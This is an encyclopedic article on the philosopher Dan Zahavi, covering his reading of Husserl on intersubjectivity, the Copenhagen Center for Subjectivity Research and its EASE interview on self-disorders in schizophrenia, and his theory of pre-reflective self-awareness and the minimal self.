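# Dan Zahavi: Career and Work

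## How did Zahavi become a Husserl scholar, and what did he argue about Husserl?

Dan Zahavi, born in Copenhagen on 6 November 1967, is a Danish philosopher who works on consciousness, the self and how people understand one another. He is a professor at the University of Copenhagen, where he directs the Center for Subjectivity Research. He is also a leading interpreter of Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology. His writings have appeared in some thirty languages, according to *Dan Zahavi*, the curriculum vitae on the university's website. His readers include not only Husserl specialists but also philosophers of mind and psychiatrists, and much of what he has offered them grew out of an interpretation of Husserl he developed in his twenties.

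### The basic concepts

Phenomenology is the study of how things appear in experience and what makes that possible. Husserl, a mathematician by training, came to it through a problem about logic. Many of his contemporaries held that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to think, so that logic belongs to psychology. Husserl attacked this view in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, now written by Zahavi, illustrates the argument with the Pythagorean theorem. Two people who think of the theorem have separate thought processes, but they think of the same theorem. If the theorem were only the thinking, nobody could think the same thing twice, and there could be no science, including psychology. Yet people know the theorem only in their own passing acts of thought, and Husserl kept returning to the question of how such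 acts can reach something objective.

His answer starts from intentionality, the directedness of experience. We always see, wish for or fear something. Suppose I believe that my passport is in the desk drawer, then open the drawer and see it. Both experiences concern the passport itself, but at first I merely meant it, and now I have it in front of me. For Husserl, knowledge consists in this kind of match between what one means and what one finds.

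Transcendental philosophy, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, asks under what conditions experience and knowledge of an objective world are possible. Husserl openly took up this project in 1913, in *Ideas I*, to the dismay of many early followers. He asked philosophers to suspend the everyday assumption that the world is simply there, in order to examine how it comes to count as real. He wrote that consciousness "constitutes" its objects, a term that is easily misunderstood, and much of the dispute about Husserl concerns its meaning. On Zahavi's reading, to constitute a thing is to let it appear as the thing it is, not to create it.

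The remaining topic is intersubjectivity, the relations between subjects, including how they understand one another and share a world. If philosophy has to begin with what appears to me, it is not obvious how it can account for other people.

### Education and early posts

When Zahavi was 12, he asked his mother for Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy*, a popular history. He told Richard Marshall in an interview for *3:AM Magazine* that he did not understand much of it, but the account of Plato made him decide on philosophy. He chose modern languages at school so that he could read Kant in German, as he recalled in another interview, *Husserl, self and others* (2012), and enrolled at the University of Copenhagen straight after school. He took the exam.art., roughly a bachelor's degree, in 1988. He was then reading mostly Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and Kant, and Husserl attracted him as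 a possible synthesis of Aristotle and Kant. His hope of fitting Aristotle's realism about things into a Kantian framework may partly explain why he later resisted reading Husserl as concerned only with the contents of the mind.

Zahavi researched his master's thesis with the Husserl scholar Klaus Held at Wuppertal, Germany, where he spent 16 months in 1989–90 on a German exchange grant. Held had been an assistant to Ludwig Landgrebe, who had been an assistant to Husserl. The thesis, on Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, earned Zahavi the cand.phil., the Danish master's degree, in 1991. It became his first book, *Intentionalität und Konstitution*, in 1992.

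He then spent 13 months in 1992–93 at the Husserl Archives in Leuven, Belgium. Husserl wrote every day but published little, and he left about 45,000 pages at his death. He believed these held the most important part of his work. Hermann Leo Van Breda, a young Franciscan, smuggled the research manuscripts out of Nazi Germany to Belgium, so a doctoral student in Leuven could read work that most of Husserl's critics had never seen. After four more months at Boston College, Zahavi received his doctorate from Leuven in 1994, summa cum laude. In *Empathy and mirroring*, he names the Husserl scholar Rudolf Bernet as his supervisor. The thesis was published in 1996 as *Husserl und die transzendentale Intersubjektivität* and in English in 2001.

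In 1995 Zahavi did ten months of postdoctoral research at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. In Copenhagen he was assistant research professor from 1995 and assistant professor from 1997. In 1999 he earned the dr.phil., a higher Danish doctorate that requires defending a second large piece of work after the PhD, with *Self-Awareness and Alterity*, a book on self-consciousness. The University of Copenhagen describes the degree as the Danish "Habilitation", after the German qualification for a university career. That autumn he was visiting professor at Stony Brook in New York State. He spent 2000–01 as senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities and 2001–02 as associate research professor of educational philosophy at the Danish University of Education. He used only six months of a two-year fellowship there because in 2002 he became professor and head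 of the new center in Copenhagen.

### The charge of solipsism

Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists, or that one can never know whether there are others. Critics have often accused Husserl of it, and Zahavi concedes in *The Later Husserl*, a chapter of his introduction to Husserl, that the charge looks plausible. Husserl's method seems to confine philosophers to their own consciousness. In the *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), Husserl goes further and sets aside everything in experience that depends in any way on other people, to see what a single ego could manage alone. It is hard to see how to get from there to another person. Whatever I constitute seems to be my product, which another person is not, and I don't experience another person's mind as its owner does. On the usual account, Husserl noticed the problem late and failed to solve it, while his successors Martin Heidegger,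 Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty understood from early on that other people matter.

Some interpreters argued that the failure had a deeper cause. They said Husserl was a phenomenalist, someone who reduces things to contents of a mind, so no theory of other minds could have saved him from solipsism. Zahavi reasoned in the opposite direction, telling Marshall that Husserl cannot have been a phenomenalist because he gives the community of subjects a fundamental role in explaining objectivity. This argument depends on showing that Husserl did give other subjects this role, and that he had reasons for it beyond wanting to escape solipsism.

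Zahavi (1997), in *Horizontal Intentionality and Transcendental Intersubjectivity*, finds one such reason in the perception of an armchair. I see only the front, yet I see an armchair and not a façade, so my seeing must include some awareness of the hidden sides. Zahavi concludes that these are sides somebody else could see while I see the front. He argues that they cannot be the sides I saw earlier or could see if I walked round, because the front belongs to something that has a back now, and those views would only supply more fronts at other times. Nor can they be what I would be seeing if I stood over there at this moment. I cannot be in both places at once, so that perception is a fiction, and a real chair cannot consist partly of the correlates of fictions.

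In Zahavi's reading of Husserl, perceiving a chair involves a reference to an open range of possible perceivers, which Husserl called "open intersubjectivity". Nobody else has to be in the room, and a single onlooker would not be enough, since the chair has indefinitely many sides. If this is right, a solipsism that rules out even the possibility of other subjects conflicts with the perception of ordinary objects. Zahavi says explicitly that the argument does not prove that other people exist.

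The argument depends heavily on dismissing my imagined view from the other side of the chair. A merely possible onlooker is no more actual than a merely possible me, so Zahavi has to explain why the onlooker's view would make the back of the chair real while mine would make it fictitious. His answer has to be that the onlooker's view can exist together with my current one, whereas my own view from the other side cannot. That difference is real, but it may not settle the matter, because one might simply take the back to be there without thinking of it as visible to anyone in particular.

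Possible onlookers are only half of the account. Husserl also thought that I must at some point have met an actual other subject in order to experience something as objective, as valid for everyone. Once I experience that you see the same chair, I can no longer treat it as a mere correlate of my own experience. This works only if you are really somebody else. Zahavi borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein: finding the same report in several copies of one newspaper confirms nothing. Husserl therefore needs the other mind to be inaccessible, although this had looked like the great obstacle. If I had your experiences the way you have them, you would be a part of me and your agreement would confirm nothing. I also discover that I am an other for you, one subject among many, so my own perspective is no longer privileged.

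Someone sitting alone at a computer has no doubt that it is real, which is awkward for the view that objectivity depends on other subjects. Husserl himself wrote that even if a plague killed everyone else, his experience of the world would still depend on other subjects. Zahavi handles this by separating the first encounter with others, which permanently changes what "real" can mean to a person, from all later encounters, which confirm particular claims to reality. Any given encounter may turn out to be a hallucination, but the connection between objectivity and other subjects does not depend on any single one.

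Zahavi calls the result an intersubjective transformation of transcendental philosophy. It keeps Kant's question about the conditions of an objective world, but a single subject can no longer satisfy those conditions. Zahavi departs from what Husserl usually wrote on one point. Husserl normally treats the meeting with an embodied person as the basis for the open reference to possible others, and Zahavi reverses that order. His best evidence is a late manuscript in which Husserl asks whether empathy merely uncovers a community that was already there, and answers yes a page later. This is good evidence that Husserl came to doubt his earlier view but weaker evidence that he reached a settled doctrine, and Zahavi himself claims only that Husserl "at the very least" came to question his earlier view.

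### Before language

The 1996 book is, according to its subtitle, an answer to the "language-pragmatic" critique made by the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. They too wanted to replace Kant's solitary subject with a community, which they looked for in linguistic communication. Zahavi's first point against them is that Husserl had already carried out the transformation for which they became known.

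Zahavi also argued that intersubjectivity begins before language. He told Marshall that no phenomenologist denies that language creates new forms of it, since without language people could not preserve a tradition or accumulate knowledge as they do. But some forms come before speech and rest on the expressive body. *Beyond Empathy* (Zahavi, 2001) collects several from the phenomenological tradition. Max Scheler, a contemporary of Husserl, held that we see joy in laughter and shame in a blush without inferring them. He pointed out that infants and animals, who hardly reason by analogy, also respond to others as minded. Heidegger noticed that tools refer to other people, such as those who made them or will use what is made with them, even when the workshop is empty. Husserl found a similar reference to others in the unseen sides of things. He also called the relation between mother and child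 the most original of all relations, and thought that it precedes the experience of mere physical objects.

When Zahavi wrote the dissertation, he had no empirical evidence for its claims. Around 1995 or 1996 he came across *The Interpersonal World of the Infant* by Daniel Stern, a psychoanalyst and developmental psychologist whose approach to the relation between self and other was close to his own but drew on the study of infants. He has described the book as a wake-up call that made him see that a philosopher could work fruitfully with empirical science. He also thinks that developmental psychology has proved the phenomenologists right against the language-centred view.

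Infants deal with other people long before they talk, so it is probably wrong that all intersubjectivity starts with language. Apel and Habermas could accept this and still hold that objectivity in the full sense, where people give reasons and contest each other's claims, needs language. Findings about infant development don't settle that question. To answer Apel and Habermas, Zahavi needs the armchair example and the analysis of encounters with other people, which are meant to show that even wordless perception presents things as there for everyone.

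### From the textbook to *Husserl's Legacy*

Anthony Steinbock and Natalie Depraz published books on Husserl's theory of intersubjectivity a few months before Zahavi's came out in 1996. The three scholars dealt with different aspects of the theory, but all drew on a wide range of sources and rejected the reading of Husserl as a near-solipsist. Colleagues began to class them together as a new generation of revisionists.

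Zahavi presented his revised reading of Husserl to a general audience in a short introduction, first published in Danish in 1997. Stanford University Press issued the English version, *Husserl's Phenomenology*, in December 2002, with 2003 as its official year, and translations into German, Chinese, Persian, Korean and a number of other languages followed. In the book, Zahavi disputes the common belief that Husserl stayed a Cartesian to the end, with a pure subject that constitutes both the world and other people. He also complains that critics have concentrated on the fifth of the *Cartesian Meditations* and on whether its account of recognising another person's body succeeds. Even if that account failed, he argues, the rest of Husserl's investigation would survive, because Husserl worked with several kinds of intersubjectivity. One of them, distinct from face-to-face meetings, is the tradition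 that people grow into, with its unwritten rules about how "one" judges or holds a fork.

The introduction left a larger question open. If reality is what a community of subjects can experience, does phenomenology describe what there is, or only how things seem? In *Contemporary Phenomenology at Its Best* (2014), an interview with Andrei Simionescu-Panait, Zahavi said he was planning a book on this question. Oxford University Press published it in 2017 as *Husserl's Legacy*.

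Its most distinctive claim is that the early Husserl of the *Logical Investigations* put metaphysical questions aside and the later Husserl took them up. On what Zahavi calls the dominant reading, the early Husserl was a metaphysical realist, who held that the world exists independently of minds, and only the later Husserl put such questions aside. Zahavi argues that while Husserl's phenomenology was limited to describing experiences, he could describe both perceiving a tree and hallucinating one without deciding whether physical reality depends on minds. After the transcendental turn, Husserl rejected the idea of a reality that is in principle beyond all experience, and he defined objective reality as what a community of minds would agree on at the end of inquiry. Zahavi remarked to Marshall that if Husserl had been as reluctant about metaphysics as people say, it would be hard to understand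 how he could so firmly reject both phenomenalism and metaphysical realism.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. A philosopher can reject two rival answers because the question seems confused, and this would also be a kind of neutrality. The late Husserl has a metaphysical position because he holds a positive thesis, that to be real is to be open to the experience of a community. The work on intersubjectivity matters here because a reality tied to one mind would be phenomenalism again.

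Thomas Nenon, reviewing *Husserl's Legacy* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, called the book clear and persuasive. He explained that its thesis allows that some physical objects existed before there were human beings, that others exist now without anyone knowing of them, and that when we succeed in knowing something, we know the object itself. Zahavi argues mainly with people who think that only nature as physics describes it is real. Nenon's reservation is that Zahavi mentions only in passing the many other things Husserl counted as real, such as numbers, tools and persons. Nenon also noted that the book covers only theoretical philosophy, although Husserl's account of persons has consequences for freedom and moral responsibility.

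The oldest part of Zahavi's reading of Husserl, his account of intersubjectivity, has met a more serious challenge. In *Zahavi's Interpretation of Edmund Husserl's Theory of Intersubjectivity and Its Limits*, Paul-Gabriel Sandu (2026), a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, argues that Zahavi has not cleared Husserl of solipsism, because Zahavi's Husserl still starts from an ego. Like Zahavi, Sandu appeals to the late manuscripts, but he finds in them a flow of experience that does not yet belong to anybody and that underlies both the single subject and the community of subjects. He thinks Zahavi wrongly treats this level as a layer inside the ego. Sandu would explain how there comes to be one objective world through Husserl's analysis of time, in particular the way each present impression is held on to as it slips into the past.

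Zahavi's earlier writings begin to answer this. In *The Later Husserl*, he insisted that intersubjectivity is a relation between subjects, and that without the difference between the person who experiences and the person they encounter there would be only "an undifferentiated collectivity". A flow that belongs to nobody may avoid solipsism, but only by having no others in it. Sandu could respond that the flow is supposed to come before the difference between self and other and explain it, which is a fair description of what Husserl was attempting in some of those manuscripts. The disagreement is then about whether experience can exist without being somebody's.

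## What is the Center for Subjectivity Research, and what has it done?

The question of whether an experience can exist without being somebody's also arises in psychiatry. Josef Parnas, a psychiatrist at Hvidovre Hospital in Copenhagen, had patients who said that some of their thoughts did not feel like their own, though they did not doubt that the thoughts arose in their own minds. In 2001 Parnas, Zahavi and the philosopher of religion Arne Grøn applied to the Danish National Research Foundation for funding to study human subjectivity together. The Center for Subjectivity Research (CFS) opened at the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Theology on 1 March 2002. Zahavi was 34 when he became its director.

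In the Center for Subjectivity Research's volume *CFS 2002–2012*, the founders recalled that consciousness research was booming at the time, while the word "subjectivity" sounded problematic. They chose it anyway, though they themselves called it *altmodisch* (old-fashioned), because of its history. Cognitive scientists had only recently come to regard the subjective side of consciousness as worth investigating, but philosophers in the German and French traditions had worked on it since Descartes and especially since Kant. The founders thought that people who ignored this work would miss insights they could use.

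The term also covers more than consciousness. According to the center's *Annual report* for 2002, the aim was to study how a subject relates to the world, to itself and to others. Zahavi's books had already dealt with these themes. He led the work on phenomenology and the philosophy of mind, and Parnas led the work on psychopathology. Grøn was responsible for philosophy of religion and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. He often drew on Søren Kierkegaard to study how people understand themselves when they reach the limits of what they can grasp or do. All three were supposed to contribute to the same question, whether natural science can account for subjectivity.

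### Money, visitors and arguments

The foundation gave CFS 16.6 million kroner for 2002–2007 and 19 million for 2007–2012, according to the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Project archive*. This was a normal amount for the humanities but small for science. *Reaching for the stars*, the foundation's brochure about its centers, lists 34.9 million over about eight years for a center on the ancient Black Sea region and 76 million over ten years for a brain research center in Aarhus.

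The founders used the grant to attract other money. In 2002 the Faculty of Theology, the research council for the humanities and a graduate school of neuroscience each paid the salary of one of the four doctoral students. Hvidovre Hospital paid for a research assistant and the first three months of a postdoc. By 2012 CFS and its researchers had raised 78.2 million kroner, more than half of it from sources other than the foundation.

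The center spent much of this money on people, including guests from abroad. CFS had 46 of them in 2003 and more than 60 in 2008. The British philosopher Galen Strawson spent the autumn of 2003 there, working on the idea that a self lasts three seconds at most, so a human life contains a great many selves. He later wrote that important details of his book *Selves* (2009) would have been different without the phenomenologists he met in Copenhagen. He also thought that a good part of the center's energy came from clashes of ideas and from misunderstanding. He argued that people who misread each other get irritated and then have to tighten their arguments.

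Strawson and the German social philosopher Axel Honneth sat on the advisory board. Honneth at first left his invitation unanswered because he expected long meetings about administration. He joined after Zahavi wrote again to explain that the founders wanted a team of researchers, not managers. Zahavi combined the board's meetings with conferences, where Honneth encountered research on autism and mirror neurons relevant to his theory of recognition, the idea that people need acknowledgement from others to form a healthy identity.

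Teaching grew more slowly. The early conferences often doubled as courses for doctoral students, and in 2008 CFS held two summer schools, one on self-disorders. The annual Copenhagen Summer School in Phenomenology and Philosophy of Mind began in August 2010 as a five-day course, and CFS is advertising the one for 2027.

The foundation's support ended in 2012. Honneth hoped that the center would survive, "probably under a different name or within another institutional setting". It kept its name and has relied on project grants since then. In January 2013 Zahavi, Parnas and the philosopher Søren Overgaard won 8.4 million kroner from the university to study how schizophrenia disturbs the capacity to think and act as a "we" (Center for Subjectivity Research, *UCPH Excellence Programme for Interdisciplinary Research*, 2013). A European training network brought in 3.7 million. Later projects dealt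 with empathy, shared emotions and political antagonism, and a European Research Council grant funded "Who Are We?", a project on collective intentionality. According to the abstract of a 2024 lecture Zahavi gave on the center's history at the Danish Institute for Advanced Study (DIAS, 2024), external funding since 2002 exceeds 140 million kroner, so the center has raised over 60 million since it lost its core grant. It has had more than 80 employees and 250 guest researchers.

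CFS moved from Theology to the Faculty of Humanities in 2006 and now belongs to that faculty's Department of Communication. It will celebrate its 25th anniversary on 2 March 2027.

### Starting from the patient

The work with psychiatry began with four years of interviews, in which Parnas and his colleague Lennart Jansson talked to about 100 consecutive patients on their first admission to the psychiatric department at Hvidovre. They wanted to understand schizophrenic autism, which in older psychiatry means withdrawal from the shared world. Parnas, Møller and colleagues reported in *EASE* (2005) that most of the patients described either a long-standing inner emptiness or a more recent feeling that they were changing into something else.

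Psychiatrists should describe such experiences in detail before they try to explain them, because different experiences can look alike. Everybody has thoughts that pop up from nowhere, and normally nobody wonders whose they are. For some patients, however, such a thought feels anonymous. Its content may be trivial, and an observer may notice nothing. The two cases differ only in how the thought is present to the person who has it. A researcher who simply counted unbidden thoughts would group healthy people with patients, and could then look for the cause of something that isn't a single phenomenon.

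Looking for the self in the brain carries a similar danger. In 2003 Parnas was preparing to compare psychiatric patients with people who had frontal lobe damage, because cognitive scientists associated schizophrenia with poor frontal functioning and thought that parts of the same region let people represent themselves. But a test of self-representation would miss the problem in someone who could describe their own character perfectly well and still found their thoughts strangely impersonal. Zahavi similarly argued that theories explaining autism as the lack of a "theory of mind", first about other people and then about oneself, lacked a sound account of self-awareness.

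I take this as an argument about where to start, since researchers can also correct a description after learning about causes. Two patients may use the same words for experiences that turn out to have different causes, and researchers would then have to go back and ask better questions.

Self-disorders are disturbances in the basic sense of being the subject of one's experience, which Zahavi calls the minimal self. Ordinarily, having an experience includes being aware of it as one's own, so a person in pain doesn't have to work out who is in pain. Parnas and colleagues give examples of how this awareness can be disturbed. One man felt that he existed as a thing, like a refrigerator, and not as a human being. A woman felt that her innermost identity had disappeared. Some patients cannot tell whether they are remembering an event or a fantasy, and others feel while reading that somebody else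 is reading along.

These are not yet delusions, because patients usually describe them using "as if". The boundary is clearest when thoughts become audible. A patient may hear their own thoughts inwardly but know that nobody else can. If they leave the room for fear that others can hear the thoughts too, the interviewer counts the experience as a psychotic symptom.

### The EASE interview

Neither main diagnostic manual of the time treated self-disorders as important features of schizophrenia, and many patients had never mentioned them to anyone. Some thought no one else had ever felt this way. Parnas and his colleagues developed an interview to record such experiences systematically, the EASE (Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience), and published it in 2005.

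They began with what patients had said, and borrowed and revised items from an older checklist made by psychiatrists in Bonn. In 2003 they collected material from newly admitted patients, analysed the concepts behind the items and tried the items out again in the clinic. According to the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Annual report* for that year, Zahavi's part was to meet with Parnas and check whether the items were phenomenologically consistent, for example whether two items really picked out different experiences. Zahavi is the last of the manual's seven authors. The manual's account of self-awareness matches his own, since it treats the self as a feature of how experience is given and not as an object that people find when they look inward. The psychiatrists handled the clinical side and taught the training courses.

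The EASE has 57 items in five groups. The first two groups, on the stream of consciousness and on self-awareness, contain 35 of them. The other three cover bodily experience, the boundary between oneself and other people, and changes in a person's whole outlook. The last group includes solipsistic experiences, so patients may live through the solipsism that critics held against Husserl's philosophy.

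An interview takes about 90 minutes. The interviewer starts with school, work and friends, then asks about concentration and memory, which sound like ordinary medical questions, and only then asks about stranger experiences. The interviewer may offer examples but must never accept a simple "yes", so patients have to describe at least one instance in their own words. The interviewer then varies the example, much as Husserl did, to find out which features are essential. If a patient complains of racing thoughts, the interviewer asks whether the thoughts share a theme, as in ordinary brooding, or are unrelated.

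Patients mostly answer in metaphors. One said it felt like having a swarm of bees in the head. Parnas and colleagues advise against treating such a metaphor as a mere manner of speaking that hides the real experience. An experience of this kind has never been put into words, and they think the metaphor is the first step in grasping it. They may be right, but the interviewer then has to be careful, because suggesting an image could shape what the patient goes on to report. The researchers acknowledge that a patient pressed too hard may start talking about something else.

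Interviewers need previous clinical experience and a three-day course. When the authors rated videotaped interviews with 14 inpatients, their agreement on single items ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are good, but the sample is very small. The raters also watched the same interviews, and two interviewers who each talked to the patient might get different answers. The authors warn against using the EASE alone to make a diagnosis.

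### Do self-disorders mark out schizophrenia?

Parnas and the American psychologist Louis Sass proposed in 2003 that a disturbed basic self is the core of the schizophrenia spectrum, which includes schizophrenia and the milder schizotypal disorder. If so, self-disorders should be common within the spectrum and rare outside it. *Basic Self-disorders Across Psychiatric Diagnoses and Risk Syndromes* (Estradé, La-Torraca-Vittori and colleagues, May 2026) pooled 38 studies that had used the EASE. Parnas co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check. Most of the studies simply counted how many of the 57 experiences a person had had.

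| Group | Samples | People | Mean EASE score (0–57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizotypal disorder | 6 | 94 | 19.1 |
| Schizophrenia-spectrum psychosis | 14 | 334 | 17.8 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 1 | 27 | 14.7 |
| High risk of psychosis | 10 | 230 | 13.9 |
| Panic disorder | 1 | 47 | 13.1 |
| Other psychoses | 4 | 48 | 8.6 |
| Asperger's syndrome | 1 | 22 | 7.4 |
| Affective disorders | 1 | 9 | 5.7 |
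| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1 | 12 | 5.3 |
| Healthy people | 4 | 130 | 0.8 |

The overall pattern fits the theory well. Psychosis alone does not explain the scores, since patients with other psychoses scored about half as high as those with schizophrenia, while people with schizotypal disorder, who are not psychotic, scored highest. Diagnostic group accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between studies, and for 90 per cent when Estradé and colleagues kept only the 30 best samples. Some of that increase was to be expected, because studies were judged partly on whether researchers had screened non-psychotic patients for schizotypal traits, which tends to keep high scorers out of the comparison groups.

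The borderline and panic patients are harder to reconcile with the theory. An earlier study had proposed that a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis becomes likely above a score of 11, and both groups average more than that. Estradé and colleagues note that the panic patients were severe cases who had not responded to treatment, and that nobody had systematically checked them for schizotypal traits. Many of the borderline patients had other disorders as well. Some of these patients may have belonged to the schizophrenia spectrum without being diagnosed, but if a high score is itself the reason to suspect this, no patient could ever count against the theory. An independent diagnosis would be needed to find out, and so far only one sample of each group has been studied.

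The meta-analysis doesn't establish whether self-disorders predict schizophrenia. People at high risk of psychosis score between healthy people and those already ill, as one would expect if self-disorders come first. But the meta-analysis used only the scores from the start of each study, and most of the studies didn't follow up with their patients, so we can't learn from it which of the people at risk later became ill.

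### How much influence has it had?

Most of the praise for CFS comes from people connected with it. The 2012 volume contains tributes from six advisers. Among them, Sass said he knew of no comparable center, and the developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat called CFS a place of resistance to reductionism. Honneth had helped with the applications for further funding. The advisers are most convincing when they describe changes in their own work, as Strawson did.

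Fewer assessments come from outside the center. The foundation renewed and increased its grant in 2007, which is some evidence in the center's favor. *Kartleggingsinstrument for selvopplevelsen ved psykose* (2006), a notice in a Norwegian psychology journal, introduced the new interview to clinicians and described many of its items as clearly illustrated, but did not test it. The university's independent newspaper, the University Post, called CFS "one of the most mysterious and obscure research centers on campus" in *Schizophrenia and snacks at Centre for Subjectivity*, an article about an open afternoon. Zahavi admitted that the center had never given a general introduction to its research before.

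The best evidence of the center's influence is that psychiatrists elsewhere use the EASE. *Prevalence and assessment of self-disorders in the schizophrenia spectrum*, a 2022 review, covered 15 studies, eight of them Danish. Four years later, ten of 38 were Danish, and the rest came from ten other countries, most often Australia and Italy. But the interview has spread largely through personal contacts. Andrea Raballo, who led two of the Italian studies, took his doctorate at CFS, and Borut Škodlar, who led the Slovenian one, was a postdoc there. Parnas was already working with groups in Melbourne and Haifa in 2008. Research centers are supposed to spread their methods this way, but as a result many tests of the theory come from people who learned it from the people who developed it.

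Theology fared worst of the parts of the original plan. Ingolf Dalferth, a theologian in Zurich and an adviser from the start, had joined partly because the combination of disciplines seemed unlikely to succeed. He judged it a great success and copied it in Zurich, but he thought it "a pity" that philosophy of religion and theology receded in the second funding period, as interest moved to developmental psychology, neuroscience, social philosophy and ethics. The programme reflects this shift. None of the six sections listed in the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Annual report* for 2008 mentions religion, although Grøn stayed and conferences on religion continued. In 2012 the founders still named hermeneutics and philosophy of religion among the traditions they wanted to bring together. The Center's website now singles out phenomenology and analytic philosophy of mind, and when Zahavi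 listed his colleagues' backgrounds in 2024, he mentioned philosophy, psychiatry, sociology, anthropology and criminology.

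## What does Zahavi argue about the self and about understanding others?

Zahavi's doctoral thesis examined how other people help make the world objective for us. His next large work, *Self-Awareness and Alterity* (1999), examined how each of us is aware of our own experience. In *Pre-Reflective Self-Awareness and Experiential Selfhood* (2017), Zahavi recalls that he kept working on both topics over the following 15 years.

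Zahavi's main claim about self-awareness is that every conscious experience includes an awareness of itself. Someone absorbed in a novel is thinking about the story, not about themselves, but they are still aware of enjoying it in a way that they aren't aware of digesting their food. Zahavi calls this pre-reflective self-consciousness, because we have it before we turn our attention to the experience. The idea and the word "pre-reflective" come from Sartre, who wrote in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that "pre-reflective consciousness is self-consciousness", though Zahavi sometimes gets credit for coining the term. Zahavi and Kriegel quote Sartre's sentence in *For-Me-Ness*.

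### The regress argument

Few people doubt that we can reflect on our experiences. Zahavi argues that we could not do so unless we were already aware of them in some other way. He developed the argument at length in 1999 and more briefly in *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005). A version of it goes back to Johann Gottlieb Fichte in the 1790s, and Dieter Henrich and other German philosophers known as the Heidelberg School revived it in the twentieth century. Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, goes through their reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

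1. A conscious experience is one that its subject is aware of having. A pain that I was not aware of in any way would not be a conscious pain.
2. Suppose this awareness always comes from reflection, that is, from a second mental state that has the experience as its object.
3. The second state is itself either conscious or unconscious.
4. If it is conscious, I must be aware of it too. By step 2 that takes a third state, which needs a fourth, and so on without end.
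5. If it is unconscious, it is hard to see how it could make the pain conscious. It would also have to present the pain as mine, and a state with no awareness of itself cannot recognise the pain as belonging to the same mind.
6. So step 2 is false. Some awareness of an experience is part of the experience and does not treat it as an object.

The point about recognition in step 5 also applies to mirrors. If I see a tired person in a red scarf reflected in a shop window, I can work out that it is me because I know I am wearing a red scarf. Each such identification relies on something I already know about myself, so I can't have learned everything I know about myself this way.

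Higher-order theorists, who explain a state's being conscious by a second state directed at it, reject step 5. David Rosenthal says that a mental state is conscious when we are aware of being in it, and that the thought that makes us aware of it is usually unconscious. If he is right, there is no regress. Zahavi asks why one unconscious state should become conscious by being the object of another. Rosenthal can answer that a conscious state is just a state we are aware of being in, so there is nothing more to explain. The demand for recognition may also be too strong. If the higher-order thought has the form "I am in pain", it refers to whoever thinks it, and the thinker doesn't have to recognise anyone.

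The regress argument therefore does not refute higher-order theories by itself. Zahavi has a stronger objection to what some of them imply. Peter Carruthers thinks that only creatures with a theory of mind can have conscious states, and he concludes that there is nothing it is like for most animals, young infants or autistic people to feel pain. He thinks our contrary intuitions should carry no weight. Most people would sooner give up the theory, but a higher-order theorist can avoid the conclusion by holding that consciousness requires less than a theory of mind.

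Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, raises a different objection to the argument. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had used a similar regress in 1968 to show that when I think "I see a canary", I do not first find someone who sees a canary and then identify that person as myself. Schear accepts this and argues that correcting our picture of reflection removes the regress, so we no longer need a second kind of self-consciousness beneath reflection. In his view, people who can think "I" thoughts are always in a position to say what they are experiencing, but they need not be aware of it all along.

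Zahavi's 2005 book offers what looks like direct evidence that people are aware of their experiences even when they aren't reflecting on them. If you interrupt people who are reading and ask what they are doing, they can tell you at once, without observing themselves. Schear replies that they could say just as quickly that the world is more than five minutes old, although they weren't experiencing its age as they read. He compares Zahavi to someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

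In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, a reply to several later critics, Zahavi (2018) says that he was explaining Sartre in the passage about reading and that his own case rests on the regress argument. That is a fair complaint against critics who ignored the regress argument, but Schear had discussed it. Zahavi also says that the refrigerator comparison leaves it mysterious how reflection could light up an experience that was dark before. Schear would say that the capacity for first-person thought does this, much as a switch in the door turns on the light. But he offers that account for mature experience, whereas Zahavi and Kriegel attribute pre-reflective self-consciousness to everything that has experiences, including animals. They can therefore say that a baby's hunger is present to the baby, while Schear needs some other account of the baby's experience.

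### From for-me-ness to a self

In *Subjectivity and Selfhood*, Zahavi asks readers to imagine seeing a green apple, then seeing a yellow lemon, and then remembering the lemon. The first and last experiences have different objects, and one is a perception while the other is a memory. But both are present to the person who has them in a way they are present to nobody else. Zahavi calls this feature of experience its for-me-ness, and he identifies the minimal self, the most basic kind of self, with it.

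This differs from the usual idea that a self is something that *has* experiences. If the usual idea is right, we could be aware of a pain without being aware of a self, just as we can notice a noise without noticing what makes it. The philosopher Marie Guillot raised this objection in 2017. Zahavi answers that it applies only if the self and the experience are two things, and he denies that they are. He agrees with Guillot that we can be aware of an experience without thinking that we own it, and he thinks we rarely have that thought unless we reflect. He gives the example of running for a bus, when he is thinking about the bus.

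In *Selves*, Galen Strawson ties the self to experience as closely as Zahavi does. But Strawson gives each experience its own subject, while Zahavi thinks one minimal self can run through many changing experiences. It is less clear how long this self lasts. Zahavi told Marshall that remembering an episode is some evidence that the same self was there, but he did not claim to know what to say about false memories or forgotten periods of life.

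A minimal self has no character, values or plans, so it cannot be all we mean when we ask who somebody is. Philosophers such as Paul Ricoeur and Alasdair MacIntyre say that people answer this question by telling a story about their lives. They learn the language for such stories from other people, who also partly write the stories. Daniel Dennett goes further and calls the self a fiction. He imagines a robot that writes a novel about someone called Gilbert. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the novel. Dennett says that Gilbert is not real and that human selves are no more real than he is.

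Zahavi accepts that people construct a narrative self, and he does not think this makes it unreal. But he argues that stories cannot be the whole of selfhood, because a person must already have a first-person perspective to experience their life as a story. He therefore accepts both a narrative self and a minimal self, which consists of this first-person perspective. The minimal self does not depend on other people, but the richer layers of selfhood do, since they involve language and norms.

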